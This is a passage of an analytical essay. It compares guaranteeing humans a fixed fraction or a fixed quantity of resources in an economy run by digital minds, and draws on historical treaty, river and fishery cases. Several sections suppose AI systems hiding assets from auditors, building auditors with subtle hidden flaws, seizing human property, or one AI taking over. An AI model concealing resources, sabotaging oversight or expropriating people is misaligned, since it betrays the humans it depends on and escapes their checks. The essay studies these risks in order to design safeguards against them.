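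The incentive to hide assets grows with the fraction. Hiding a billion dollars from a yearly levy of 0.01% of wealth saves the owner 100,000 dollars a year, which may not be worth the trouble. Hiding it from a 4% levy saves 40 million dollars a year.

Computing hardware might be easier to inspect than company accounts. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that would have full access to a private computer, report whether it found anything illegal, and then discard its memories of the visit. Everyone could check its source code. A similar inspector could report the value or capacity of what it found without revealing trade secrets. But better cryptography might make some things easier to hide, and an inspector can only visit computers that somebody knows about.

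Humans would also need to trust the auditor. If digital minds built it, they might include a flaw too subtle for humans to find. Bostrom and Shulman address a similar problem with AIs that enforce treaties, and suggest that the less sophisticated party build the AI and the more sophisticated party inspect and accept it. Humans could likewise build the auditor and digital minds could check it. This works only if humans can still build an auditor capable of auditing an economy they may no longer understand.

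### Counting new resources in space

Expansion into space can dilute a one-off grant even if humans save everything. Suppose humans own 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and digital minds then capture the rest of the Sun's output. Unless the humans invested in that expansion, their share of the energy in use falls by a factor of about two billion. A standing claim avoids this if the agreement covers new resources. The agreement must also specify whether a star counts when somebody claims it, reaches it or starts using its energy.

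Distance makes the count out of date. If settlers spread from Earth in all directions at half the speed of light, they reach a star 100 light years away after 200 years, and the news takes another 100 years to come back. An auditor on Earth would therefore always see only two-thirds of the true radius of settlement, or about 30% of the settled volume. If the settlers travelled at 99% of the speed of light, she would see about 13%. These figures ignore the expansion of the universe, which would make the delays longer for distant galaxies.

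Humans could take their share as resources are claimed, so nobody would have to work out the total value. For every 10,000 stars settlers claimed, they would set one aside for humans. The settlers would have a reason to choose the dimmest, but a lottery would solve this, since a randomly chosen star is worth as much, on average, as the others. The method needs an honest lottery and an honest record in every region. It suits stars better than companies, because a company can change its value or split in two long after the draw.

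### The smaller task for a fixed quantity

With a fixed quantity, humans mostly have to measure what they receive. A person entitled to 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year can read her own meter and doesn't need to know the true size of the economy. The same goes for a group that owns particular land. A money payment is harder to check because it needs a price index, but people can compile an index of what humans buy without information from inside the digital economy.

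Even with a fixed quantity, someone has to decide how much each digital mind pays. If they pay in proportion to their wealth, each has a reason to understate it. But when humans are owed a fixed quantity Q, whatever one digital mind avoids paying falls on the others, so they have a reason to expose the understatement. Under a fixed fraction, the digital minds can all gain at humans' expense by understating the total together. A fixed quantity therefore leaves most of the checking to the digital minds, who are best able to do it.

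The size of the economy matters again if the payers say they can't afford Q. Humans would then need to know whether the economy had shrunk, and they might have no working system for finding out. When the economy is many times larger than Q, a rough lower estimate is enough to check the payers' claim. For example, an auditor who can verify 1% of an economy 10,000 times the size of Q has found 100 times what humans are owed.

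## Which guarantee is more likely to be kept

An accurate audit doesn't help if the digital minds who pay for the guarantee decide to stop paying. They would gain fR a year by breaking a fixed fraction and Q a year by breaking a fixed quantity. But breaking either guarantee would also have drawbacks, since they might have to fight humans, persuade one another to take part, and live afterwards in an economy where owners trust the law less.

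### Temptation as the economy grows

Suppose that breaking either guarantee costs k × R^a. The constant k sets the size of the cost, and a sets how fast it rises with the economy. If a is 0, the cost is the same in every economy, and if a is 1, it rises in proportion to output. Temptation can then be measured as the gain divided by the cost:

fixed fraction: fR / (k × R^a) = (f/k) × R^(1 − a)

fixed quantity: Q / (k × R^a) = (Q/k) × R^(−a)

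Dividing the second by the first gives Q/(fR), the crossover size divided by the current size of the economy. Because k and a cancel out, each doubling of the economy halves the temptation to break a quantity relative to the temptation to break a fraction, whatever the cost of a breach, and each halving doubles it.

The table uses the earlier guarantees of 0.01% and 100 trillion dollars a year. It assumes that a = 1/2 and that a breach costs 1% of output when the economy is 100 times its present size.

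| Economy compared with today | Cost of a breach | Gain from breaking the fraction | Gain from breaking the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100 trillion dollars | 1 trillion (1% of the cost) | 100 trillion (equal to the cost) |
| 10,000 times | 1 quadrillion dollars | 100 trillion (10%) | 100 trillion (10%) |
| 1 million times | 10 quadrillion dollars | 10 quadrillion (equal to the cost) | 100 trillion (1%) |
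| 100 million times | 100 quadrillion dollars | 1 quintillion (ten times the cost) | 100 trillion (0.1%) |

Nobody knows the value of a. If a breach mainly damages trust throughout the economy, a may be close to 1, and the temptation to break a fractional guarantee stays at f/k however large the economy becomes. A share of 0.01% would be safe as long as a breach cost more than 0.01% of output. If the economy grows at 3% a year, an upheaval that set it back by 30 hours of growth would cancel the gain from seizing that share, compared with about three and a half years for a 10% share.

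Digital minds that successfully break a guarantee also avoid all later payments. If they discount the future at 5% a year and the economy grows at 3%, breaking a fixed-fraction guarantee is worth 50 times the current year's payment, and breaking a fixed-quantity guarantee is worth 20 times. The fraction then becomes more tempting to break once the economy reaches 40% of the crossover size (the size at which both guarantees require the same annual payment).

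If the economy shrinks, the fixed fraction is more likely to be kept, because a fixed quantity would take a growing share of output. Digital minds would be most tempted to break a guarantee of a fixed quantity when they had the least to spare.

Digital minds might also lose less from a breach as the economy grows, which would make *a* negative. Bostrom and Shulman think rivals may race to outgrow each other instead of attacking at once, because a society with access to resources in space could soon become far larger than one without it. Once one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it may be able to coerce the other with little loss to itself. Digital minds would then be increasingly tempted to break either guarantee, though the temptation would still rise faster for a fixed fraction.

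### Whether humans could defend their share

Humans who live on a fixed quantity of resources become weaker relative to digital minds as the economy grows. But humans with a fixed 0.01% of resources would almost certainly lose a war too, because their opponents would have 9,999 times as much. To defend themselves, humans would need a large fraction of the economy.

Humans might still be able to do enough damage to deter an attack. In AXRP's *48* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Guive Assadi points out that insurgents often do a lot of damage to much stronger opponents. The host, Daniel Filan, adds that richer AIs would have more valuable property for humans to destroy, but might also be much better at protecting it.

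Suppose each dollar humans spend on sabotage destroys d dollars' worth of the attackers' property, and humans would use up a fraction x of their resources this way before losing the rest. The attack pays only if

1 − x > d × x.

If d is 10, humans can deter the attack by being ready to spend just over 9% of what they have. If d is 0.1, they would have to be ready to spend about 91%. The total amount humans own cancels out, so this kind of deterrence works equally well whether humans are guaranteed a fraction or a quantity. Its success depends on d, which could fall close to zero as digital minds improve their security.

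Attackers might also capture human property undamaged. Bostrom and Shulman note that a conqueror who massacres a human population loses what those people would have produced, whereas one who hacks or replaces digital minds can keep the hardware running. Humans who do no work would be even more vulnerable, because an attacker could take over their robots and data centres without losing any valuable human labour.

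### Who would want to change the terms

Humans may want to change the agreement too. The crossover size determines who is likely to be dissatisfied.

| | Economy below the crossover size | Economy above the crossover size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction | Humans want more, because their share may be too small to live on | Digital minds want to pay less, because the amount keeps rising |
| Fixed quantity | Digital minds want to pay less, because the amount is a large part of output | Humans want more, because they are falling behind and losing positional goods |

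A grievance threatens the agreement mainly if the side that has it is powerful. Suppose humans hold most of the power at first and digital minds hold it later, when the economy is much larger. Under a fixed quantity, digital minds are dissatisfied at first and humans are dissatisfied later, when each is too weak to change the agreement. Under a fixed fraction, each side is dissatisfied while it is strong enough to change it. Humans would probably raise a 0.01% share immediately, since it would pay each of them only $1.25 a year. Digital minds might cut it later, once it had made every human extraordinarily rich.

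This is a good argument for a fixed quantity in an economy that keeps growing. But if output collapsed after digital minds had gained power, they would have both a strong reason to stop providing the resources and the power to do so. Asking for more would also be risky for humans, because reopening the agreement would let digital minds propose to provide less.

A round percentage might be easier to defend because everyone can recognise it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious solution a focal point. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but cannot communicate will each go where they expect the other to go. If everyone has accepted 1%, a digital mind that proposes 0.93% has to explain why the next proposal won't be 0.9%. A percentage also needs no annual adjustment for prices, which avoids arguments over each revision of a price index.

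But a round percentage can be cut to another that is just as memorable, such as from 1% to 0.1%, and zero is more obvious than either. A physical quantity, such as the Earth, can have a clearer boundary. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) imagines brain emulations living in a few crowded cities while humans control most of the rest of the planet. The emulations could easily buy the rest, but they care little about it beyond securing energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. If digital minds had little use for the Earth, "humans keep the Earth" could be easier to defend than any percentage.

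### Upheavals at digital speed

Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and expropriations may keep happening at their historical intervals, but measured in digital rather than human time. A human would then have to live through an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifespan.

Suppose a digital society runs 1,000 times faster than a human one and somebody tries to seize the human share once every 100 subjective years. An 80-year human life would span 80,000 subjective years and 800 attempts. If the guarantee has a 99.9% chance of surviving each attempt, its chance of surviving them all is 0.999^800, or about 45%.

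| Chance of surviving each attempt | Chance of lasting 80 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 45% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

*Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a review of Hanson's book about ems, similarly argues that a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation becomes a very high risk in each human generation. The review also predicts that ems would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations. They would vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. That share is far larger than 0.01%, so the ems would have much more to gain by taking it.

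The calculation may be too pessimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the guarantee is completely secure and an even chance that it survives each attempt with 99.8% probability. The chance of surviving the first attempt is still 99.9%, but the chance of lasting 80 years rises to 60%. Second, faster thinking doesn't speed up every part of a revolution, since digital minds could plan one in an afternoon and still need months to build the robots for it.

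The fast period could also be short. In an interview with MIT IDE, Hanson suggests that the em era might last only a year or two. At 1,000 times human speed, that would mean 10 or 20 attempts, and a guarantee with a 99.9% chance of surviving each one would have at least a 98% chance of surviving them all, though humans would then have to get through whatever followed the em era.

Growth affects the two guarantees differently. Suppose an attempt's chance of success is proportional to the temptation, as defined above. Both guarantees start at the crossover size, where the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the economy grows by 1% between attempts, or about 10% a year. The table shows each guarantee's chance of lasting 80 years.

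| How the cost of a breach changes | Fixed fraction | Fixed quantity |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same (a = 0) | 0% | 45% |
| It rises with the square root of output (a = 1/2) | 0.002% | 82% |
| It rises in proportion to output (a = 1) | 45% | 90% |
| It rises with the square of output (a = 2) | 90% | 95% |

When a is 1, most of the danger to a quantity comes in the early attempts. By the last attempt the economy is almost 3,000 times larger, so there is little to gain from taking the human share. The danger to a fraction is the same at every attempt, so its chance of surviving keeps falling. If the economy instead shrank by 0.1% between attempts, it would lose just over half its size in 80 years. The quantity's chance of surviving would then fall to 29%, while the fraction's would remain 45%.

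### Treaty-enforcing AIs

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable by enforcing permanent treaties. They call an AI built for this a treaty bot, and think that for many purposes it would have to be at least as capable as a human. Human officials retire, and their successors may care less about an old promise, but exact copies of a treaty bot could remain as committed as the first one after thousands of subjective years. The same stability could also preserve a tyranny or make a mistake in the original terms very hard to correct.

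Treaty bots could enforce a fixed quantity of land or energy more easily than a fixed fraction, since they could check the delivery without auditing the whole economy. But they would also have to remain strong enough to police the digital minds, and a force with a fixed budget would become powerless as the economy grew. The enforcers might therefore need a fixed fraction even if humans received a fixed quantity, and the digital minds would have to supply both.

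Punishment may not deter everyone. Bostrom and Shulman describe groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common goal. To deter such a group, a treaty bot might have to threaten the goal itself or punish whoever created the group. The parties would also have to trust the bot, which, like the auditor discussed earlier, could have hidden flaws.

### A majority that supports the guarantee

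Shulman and Bostrom propose creating digital minds so that a large majority have good lives, want to uphold the arrangement, and pass on that support when they design the next generation. The guarantee would then not rely entirely on force, but someone else could mass-produce minds that oppose it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest changing voting rules. For example, a person who copied herself might have to share her one vote with the copies.

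Supporters of the guarantee could also lose their majority through competition. Suppose they pay a fraction f of their income to humans and invest the rest, while opponents avoid paying and invest everything. If both earn a return r, the opponents' wealth grows faster by about r × f a year. At a 5% return and a 10% fraction, opponents who start with 1% of the wealth would have half of it after about 920 years. At a 100% return and the same fraction, this would take about 46 years. At a 5% return and a 0.01% fraction, it would take more than 900,000 years. Under a fixed quantity, the advantage of not paying shrinks as the economy grows, so opponents might never catch up.

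Creating minds that already agree with the arrangement also raises a moral problem, which is the same whether the arrangement reserves a fraction or a quantity. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to genetically engineering children to have particular opinions, which would be more controversial than teaching them values. They think the arrangement could be defensible and that the digital minds' support would strengthen the case for it, but they leave open whether it is wrong to design minds to give that support.

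### Relying on the same property law

Digital minds might also leave human wealth alone for selfish reasons. Hanson made this argument in *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST* (1994), an essay about a world in which people can copy their minds into computers, and returned to it in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*. For example, short people could perhaps overpower tall people if they acted together, but each would then have to worry about which group would be next, because the first attack would make later ones easier to organise. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are especially hard to attack, because they hear of plans early and have allies who would suffer from the attack.

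Hanson adds that organising such an attack is expensive, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. This favours a fixed quantity, since its share of a growing economy keeps falling. A 0.01% share might also be too small to attract an attack at first, but the amount at stake would grow with the economy.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, extends the argument to a world where nobody needs human labour. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's roughly one trillion dollars of wealth. They could change the constitution, and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody else would then feel their own property was safe. If AIs could own property and earn wages, they would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone.

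To show how much damage expropriation can do, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Losses on that scale would far outweigh a gain of 0.01%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone. Taking a small share from one clearly defined group could do much less damage.

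Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion with game theory. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. According to Assadi, this proposal assumes that AIs still want to hire humans. It would therefore offer less protection to people who live entirely on a reserved share.

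Filan's main objection is that AIs could distinguish owners who produce something from owners who don't, and then take human property without threatening any AI that still works. Assadi replies that today's best AIs will eventually be obsolete too, and won't want a rule that lets others seize the savings of anyone who is no longer useful. Hanson similarly expects ems to retire after a subjective century or two of work and live on at a slower speed. Retired ems would face the same dangers from wars and revolutions as humans, so the two groups could be allies. This reply is weaker if AIs can keep upgrading themselves and never need to retire.

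Digital minds could also respect one another's property while ending property rights for humans. Owners have continued to trust their own titles after other groups lost theirs. Henry VIII seized the English monasteries' land in the 1530s and sold much of it to buyers who expected to keep it. Assadi accepts that "property only for AIs" is a possible focal point, but thinks it is less likely to take hold if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually and work alongside humans in organisations. However, a guarantee reserved for biological humans clearly identifies the group that would lose its property.

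Applying Hanson's argument to a standing claim has a further weakness. The argument applies to land, shares and other assets that humans own under the same law as digital minds. A yearly payment that only digital minds fund and only humans receive is closer to a tax. Governments often change taxes without making owners fear for their property, so digital minds could abolish the payment and leave property law intact. In the 1994 essay, Hanson also warned against especially heavy taxes on uploads. The argument therefore works best for a fixed quantity that humans own outright, such as land. It could also apply to a one-off grant of a fraction, but not to the later transfers needed to keep that fraction constant.

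Even strong property rights may not last forever. If humans had a one-in-a-million chance of losing their property each year, they would have only a 37% chance of keeping it for a million years. A claim to 0.01% of the reachable universe would also be harder to monitor than a fixed quantity of nearby resources, because news that someone had seized a galaxy could take millions of years to reach its owners on Earth.

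These selfish reasons for restraint apply only if there are several powerful digital minds. If one AI outgrew everyone else combined, it would have no equals who might turn on it next. Assadi puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software research at 5% to 10%, though he calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy. After such a takeover, either guarantee would last only as long as the AI chose to honour it. An AI that cared even slightly about humans would have to give up a smaller share of its resources to honour a fixed quantity each time the economy doubled.

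## Real cases of fixed amounts and fixed percentages

Governments have often promised one group a fixed amount or percentage of something whose size later changed. In Canada, a promised sum of money stayed the same while the economy grew. On the Colorado River and in New Zealand's fisheries, governments promised more water and fish than nature could supply. In Washington State, a federal judge awarded Native American tribes half the salmon catch, and salmon numbers then declined.

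### Four dollars a year since 1875

In 1850 the Anishinaabe of the northern shores of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded more than 100,000 square kilometres to the British Crown under the two Robinson Treaties. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024) recounts the terms. The Crown promised to pay the Huron group £600 and the Superior group £500 every year, forever. This came to about $1.70 and $1.60 per person respectively in Canadian dollars, when other treaties paid $10. The Crown's negotiator justified the low offer by saying the land was poor. But each treaty had an augmentation clause, under which the annuity would rise if the land produced enough for the government to pay more without a loss. It could rise to £1 per person (then about $4), or more if the monarch allowed it.

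The promised sum went to each group as a whole, so each member's share shrank as the group grew. The Huron treaty had 1,422 beneficiaries in 1850 and about 29,900 in 2017, so an unchanged £600 would now give each person about 8 cents a year. In 1875, after years of demands from the chiefs, Canada raised the payment to $4 per person, and the total has since grown with the number of people. The payment is still $4 per person, although the ceded land now includes the cities of Sudbury and Thunder Bay.

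The Superior group sued in 2001 and the Huron group in 2014. The trial judge held that the clause entitled them to a "fair share" of the Crown's net revenue from the land's resources, which is similar to a fixed fraction of unspecified size. She refused Ontario's request to read in an inflation adjustment instead. The Supreme Court read the clause more narrowly in 2024. The Crown may decide how much to pay above $4, but it must consider an increase from time to time and decide honourably, and courts can review the decision. The Court found that the Crown had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'" (quoted in ABlawg, 2024). The Crown had not considered an increase since 1875.

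The Huron group had already settled its past claims for $10 billion, or about $334,000 per beneficiary, with Canada and Ontario each paying half. An inflation adjustment would have produced far less. The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *LLRIB says it will pursue ‘all legal action and political avenues necessary’* puts $5 from 1914 at $139.50 in 2026 money, so $4 would have become about $112 a year. At that rate, collecting $334,000 would take almost 3,000 years. The comparison is rough because the settlement also makes up for more than a century of underpayment to earlier generations, but it suggests that a claim on growth can be worth far more than protection against inflation.

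The Superior group claimed $126 billion. The Supreme Court gave the governments six months to reach an agreement with the group or set an amount themselves. According to CP24 (2026), the First Nations complained that the government representatives only listened and deferred to "decision makers". The governments then set the amount at $3.6 billion, less than 3% of the claim. The amount would have been about $4.5 billion at the Huron settlement's rate per person. The Pic Mobert First Nation told its members that, on 27 February 2026, the trial judge had found the amount reasonable. She placed it "within the range of honourable results" (Burns, 2026, *Ontario court OKs $3.6B payment to settle treaty violation*).

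Enforcing the promise was slow and could be expensive. The Superior group waited 23 years from its first claim to the Supreme Court's ruling. According to Castanet's *Judge says $510M in fees for lawyers in treaty case was unreasonable*, the Huron group's lawyers were due $510 million, a larger sum than 15 of the 21 First Nations each received, until a judge cut the fee to $23 million. The settlements also cover only the past. Dokis First Nation's *The Robinson-Huron Treaty Litigation Fund* reports that in June 2025 the Huron leaders invited both governments to negotiate the future annuity.

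First Nations whose treaties have no augmentation clause have a weaker case. The Lac La Ronge Indian Band receives $5 per person a year under Treaty 6 and asked Canada to adjust the payment to preserve its purchasing power. Canada refused in March 2026 because the treaty provides for no increases and Canada had made every payment, the Prince Albert Daily Herald reports. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation sued in July 2026 over the $5 annuity in Treaty 8, which dates from 1899 (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). A government can therefore make every fixed payment on time even after the payments have lost almost all their value.

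### A river smaller than the promises

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divided the river between an Upper Basin, mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and a Lower Basin, mainly Arizona, California and Nevada. The compact, reproduced in the Colorado Revised Statutes (*C.R.S. Section 37-61-101*), gives each basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year in perpetuity (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The Upper Basin states must also not cause the flow to the Lower Basin to fall below 75 million acre-feet in any ten consecutive years. If the river runs short, the Lower Basin is therefore like humans with a fixed quantity, while the Upper Basin, like the digital minds, gets what is left.

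The negotiators of the 1922 Colorado River Compact thought they had left about a quarter of the river undivided. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year, bringing the total promised to at least 16.5 million. Colorado Wiki's *Colorado River Compact 1922* puts the river's long-term average flow at 12.5 to 13.5 million. A wiki is weak evidence, and the average depends on which years it covers, but even an average of 15 million would be too little to meet these promises.

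If the compact had instead given each basin half of the flow, the crossover size would have been 7.5 million divided by 0.5, or 15 million acre-feet. The table leaves out Mexico's water and assumes the Lower Basin always receives its full amount.

| Yearly flow (million acre-feet) | Lower Basin, fixed amount | Upper Basin, what is left, up to 7.5 | Each basin with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
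| 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 13 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 11 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

If the flow drops from 15 million to 11 million, the river loses 27% of its water and the Upper Basin loses more than half of its share.

So far the Upper Basin has avoided the worst of this, because it has never used its full 7.5 million acre-feet. The Lower Basin took the first official shortage cuts. In 2022 Arizona lost about 18% of its allotment and California lost nothing, because a 1968 federal law ranks Arizona's main canal behind California's claims. The Upper Basin states also argue that they promised only not to *cause* the flow to fall, so they aren't responsible for a drop caused by drought.

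When the Upper Basin states divided their own water in 1948, they did not know how much there would be. They gave Arizona, which has a small corner of the Upper Basin, a fixed 50,000 acre-feet and divided the rest by percentage. In an extraordinary drought, the treaty with Mexico also allows the United States to reduce Mexico's water by the same proportion as its own.

The states may now divide the whole Colorado River by percentage. The federal rules for operating its two largest reservoirs expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states have been negotiating new ones. In 2025 they discussed sending the Lower Basin a percentage of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years, but they missed a federal deadline for a deal that November. A percentage would spread the risk of drought, but the states would have to agree on the number and on how to estimate natural flow, which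 is what the river would carry if nobody took water from it. If they cannot agree, the federal government could decide how much water to release from the main dams, which it controls, and the states could sue each other in the U.S. Supreme Court. No court has decided how much water the Upper Basin must send downstream in a long drought.

### From tonnes to percentages

New Zealand replaced fixed amounts in its fishing quotas with percentages in less than four years. On 1 October 1986 its government introduced individual transferable quotas for most fisheries, each a permanent, tradable right to catch a fixed weight of fish every year. *ITQs in New Zealand* (Mace and Sissenwine, 1992) explains that the government wanted to give the industry certainty and expected to earn money by selling more quota later. If a stock could not support the promised catch, the government would buy quota back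 at the market price, so the state bore the risk that there would be fewer fish than expected.

Officials based each person's quota on past catches, which probably encouraged exaggeration. About 1,400 of the 1,800 fishermen appealed against their figures. The catch histories for snapper added up to 12,200 tonnes, although the fleet had caught only 8,600 in the year before the system began. Before the system could start, the government spent 42.4 million New Zealand dollars buying back 15,700 tonnes of quota for various species. Mace and Sissenwine suspect that much of this money paid for fish nobody would have caught.

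Scientists then found that orange roughy, a valuable deep-water fish, was much less productive than they had believed. The allowed catch for the largest stock was three times even the most optimistic estimate of what it could sustain. Buying back enough quota for this stock alone could have cost more than $100 million. The government had collected about $144 million from quota sales, leases and annual fees in three years, but had spent it on other things. It had never set up the fund that was supposed to pay for such purchases.

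option4, a group that represents recreational fishers, published a ministry official's account of what followed. In mid-1989 the Cabinet told officials to discuss a system that would put the risk of changes in fish stocks on the industry rather than the Crown. On 1 April 1990, about a year after the government had announced its plan, every quota became a percentage of the total allowable catch.

Suppose a firm held 1,000 tonnes of quota in the Challenger stock of orange roughy, where the total was 12,000 tonnes. Under the new rule, its quota became 8.3% of the total. When the government later cut the total to 1,900 tonnes, the firm could catch only 158 tonnes. Under the old rule, it would have kept its 1,000 tonnes unless the government bought them or imposed a cut.

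The change cost the state money. The government froze the annual fees for five years and agreed to return the revenue to the industry as compensation, through a pool of 47 million dollars. But most of the fees came from the species most likely to face large cuts, so larger cuts left less money for compensation. The industry sued for 150 million dollars and settled out of court.

Fixed percentages also shifted the argument to the size of the total. Scientists put the sustainable catch of orange roughy on the Chatham Rise at 7,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. The government cut the allowed catch from 32,800 tonnes to 23,800 but postponed further cuts because the industry opposed them. Quota holders had a reason to argue for a high estimate of the stock, and humans with a fixed fraction would likewise have a reason to argue for a high estimate of output.

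The original allocation also left out part-time fishermen, whom the government had earlier removed from the fishery. Many were Māori, whose fishing rights the Treaty of Waitangi had recognised in 1840. Māori sued, and firms delayed major investments because they did not know how much quota they might lose. New Zealand still uses the percentage system, which now covers 641 fish stocks, according to the Pāua Industry Council, an abalone fishing body.

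### Half of the salmon

In 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now western Washington gave up most of their land. According to a later federal ruling, *United States of America et al., Plaintiffs, v. State of Washington*, they received small reservations, cash payments and guarantees, including the right to keep fishing. The treaties let them fish at their usual places "in common with" other citizens, but named neither a percentage nor an amount. According to Cultural Survival, tribal salmon fishing was largely confined to the reservations until 12 February 1974, when the federal judge George Boldt ruled that the tribes were entitled to half of the salmon. His ruling applied to harvestable fish, those left after enough have escaped to spawn.

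The non-tribal fleet bore the immediate loss, and the state resisted. A federal court ordered Washington's fisheries department to divide the catch equally, but the state supreme court struck down the department's rules in 1977. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Ass'n v. Tollefson* (1977), the court held that state law let the department issue rules to conserve fish but not to correct social imbalances. Federal judges then had to supervise much of the fishery.

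In *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Assn* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld most of Boldt's ruling but made the tribes' half share a maximum. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that the tribes may take up to 50% of the harvest, but no more than they need for a "moderate living". The Court gave the example of a tribe that would need less than half because it had dwindled to a few members or had abandoned fishing for other sources of support. Justice Powell and two colleagues dissented in part, objecting to reading any specified percentage into the treaties.

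Under this rule, the tribes receive whichever is smaller, the fraction or the fixed quantity. Suppose a moderate living requires 3 million fish a year. If fishermen can harvest 4 million, the tribes receive 2 million, and if they can harvest 10 million, the tribes receive only 3 million. The same rule would be a poor guarantee for humans, because it would give them the fraction while the economy was small and limit them to the fixed quantity once the economy was large.

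The upper limit has had little practical effect because salmon became scarcer. Later lawsuits were about the base, the total from which the tribes' half is calculated. In 1980 a federal judge ruled that this total includes salmon raised in hatcheries. Otherwise the tribes would have lost fish whenever hatcheries replaced wild runs. Federal courts later ordered the state to replace road culverts that blocked salmon from their spawning streams. An evenly divided Supreme Court left that order in place in 2018, and the state is still doing the work. A fixed fraction may therefore need protection against damage to the base as well as undercounting.

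### Who had the power to change the terms

| Case | Guarantee | What changed | Who bore the change | Who sought new terms | Who had authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson Treaties | 4 dollars per person, with a clause for increases | The ceded land became much more productive | The Anishinaabe, until the settlements | The Anishinaabe | Canadian courts |
| Colorado River | 7.5 million acre-feet a year for each basin | The river carried less than expected | The Upper Basin on paper, but Arizona in the first cuts | Both basins, on different terms | The federal government and the U.S. Supreme Court |
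| New Zealand fisheries | Tonnes of fish | Some stocks were smaller than expected | The state at first, then fishing firms | The state | Parliament |
| Washington salmon | Half of the catch, up to a moderate living | The tribes won half, and the runs later shrank | The non-tribal fleet at first, then both sides | The tribes, then the state and commercial fishers | Federal courts |

The Anishinaabe waited 149 years after their only increase for the Supreme Court's ruling, while New Zealand's government got out of an expensive promise in about a year. This fits the incentive model, in which a grievance threatens an agreement mainly when the aggrieved side is powerful. Neither Colorado River basin can impose its terms on the other, and their talks have dragged on.

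How well the law protected each promise also mattered. Canada's constitution protects treaty rights, so Ontario could not simply abolish the annuities. New Zealand's quotas were created by ordinary statute, so Parliament could change them with another. But constitutional protection did not make the Crown consider increasing the annuities. The augmentation clause left that decision to the Crown, which would have to pay for any increase, and for well over a century no court required it to decide.

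Both moves toward percentages came after a shortage. They are good evidence that a percentage is easier to sustain when there is less to share, but weak evidence about growth. Wealth increased greatly only in the Canadian case, where the Anishinaabe had no percentage, while Washington's tribes had a percentage of a declining resource. None of the four cases tests whether a powerful majority would keep giving a small minority a fixed fraction of an economy that had grown a millionfold.

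### Differences from a world with digital minds

Everyone in these disputes was human, so the two sides had broadly similar needs and lifespans, and a judge could form some idea of what a moderate living meant for a fishing family. Their numbers also changed slowly. The population entitled to the Robinson annuities grew about 16-fold in 167 years. A digital population that doubled every year would grow that much in four years.

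Each dispute also took place under courts or a legislature that both sides generally obeyed. Washington State fought Boldt's ruling for years, but the federal government was far stronger than the state. Canada and Ontario paid billions because their own courts held them to the treaties. Humans would need a court that digital minds obeyed even when it ruled against nearly all of them. The weaker side in these cases also survived, kept records and could eventually sue. Groups that lost everything left fewer lawsuits to study, so these four cases probably make guarantees look safer than they are.

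The courts had time to act because the economy grew slowly. The Superior group's 23 years of litigation would be far more damaging in an economy that doubled every year, because output would grow more than eight-million-fold before the ruling. For digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed, the case would last 23,000 subjective years.

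## Rules that combine a floor with a fraction

A small economy can't easily supply a fixed quantity, and a fixed fraction is too little for humans to live on until the economy is very large. Several simple rules combine the two, and each fixes a different problem.

Humans could receive the larger of a fixed quantity Q and a fraction f of total resources R. They would get Q while the economy is small and fR once R exceeds Q/f, so their share would never fall below f. This works like a fixed fraction with insurance, because digital minds make up the difference whenever fR is less than Q.

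Humans could instead receive the sum, Q + fR. This gives them a stake in growth from the first day, whereas under the larger-of rule their income doesn't rise until the crossover, which could be centuries away. The early stake is small, though, since the fraction adds only 125 dollars a year to each person's 12,500 when the economy is 100 times its present size. The sum is never more than twice the larger of the two amounts, so choosing between these two rules matters much less than choosing Q and f.

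A capped fraction gives humans fR until that amount reaches a maximum, C, and then stays at C. The cap protects digital minds from having to reserve ever more resources long after humans have what they need, but the rule doesn't guarantee humans enough in a small economy. Washington's treaty tribes have a capped fraction, with the cap set at a "moderate living".

A stepped rule applies a different percentage to each range of output, as income tax brackets do to income. For example, humans might receive 50% of output up to today's level, 1% of output from there to 100 times that level, and 0.01% of anything beyond. Since every rate is below 100%, humans can never be owed more than the economy produces.

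Applying each rate to total output would be a mistake because it would give humans a strong reason to obstruct growth. If they received 1% of total output until it reached 100 times today's level, and 0.01% of total output after that, their income would drop from $12,500 each to $125 when output passed that level. It would not recover until output had grown another hundredfold.

The table shows how many dollars a year each of 8 billion people would receive if Q is $100 trillion, f is 0.01% and the cap is $1 million per person.

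| Rule | Half of today's output | Today's output | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
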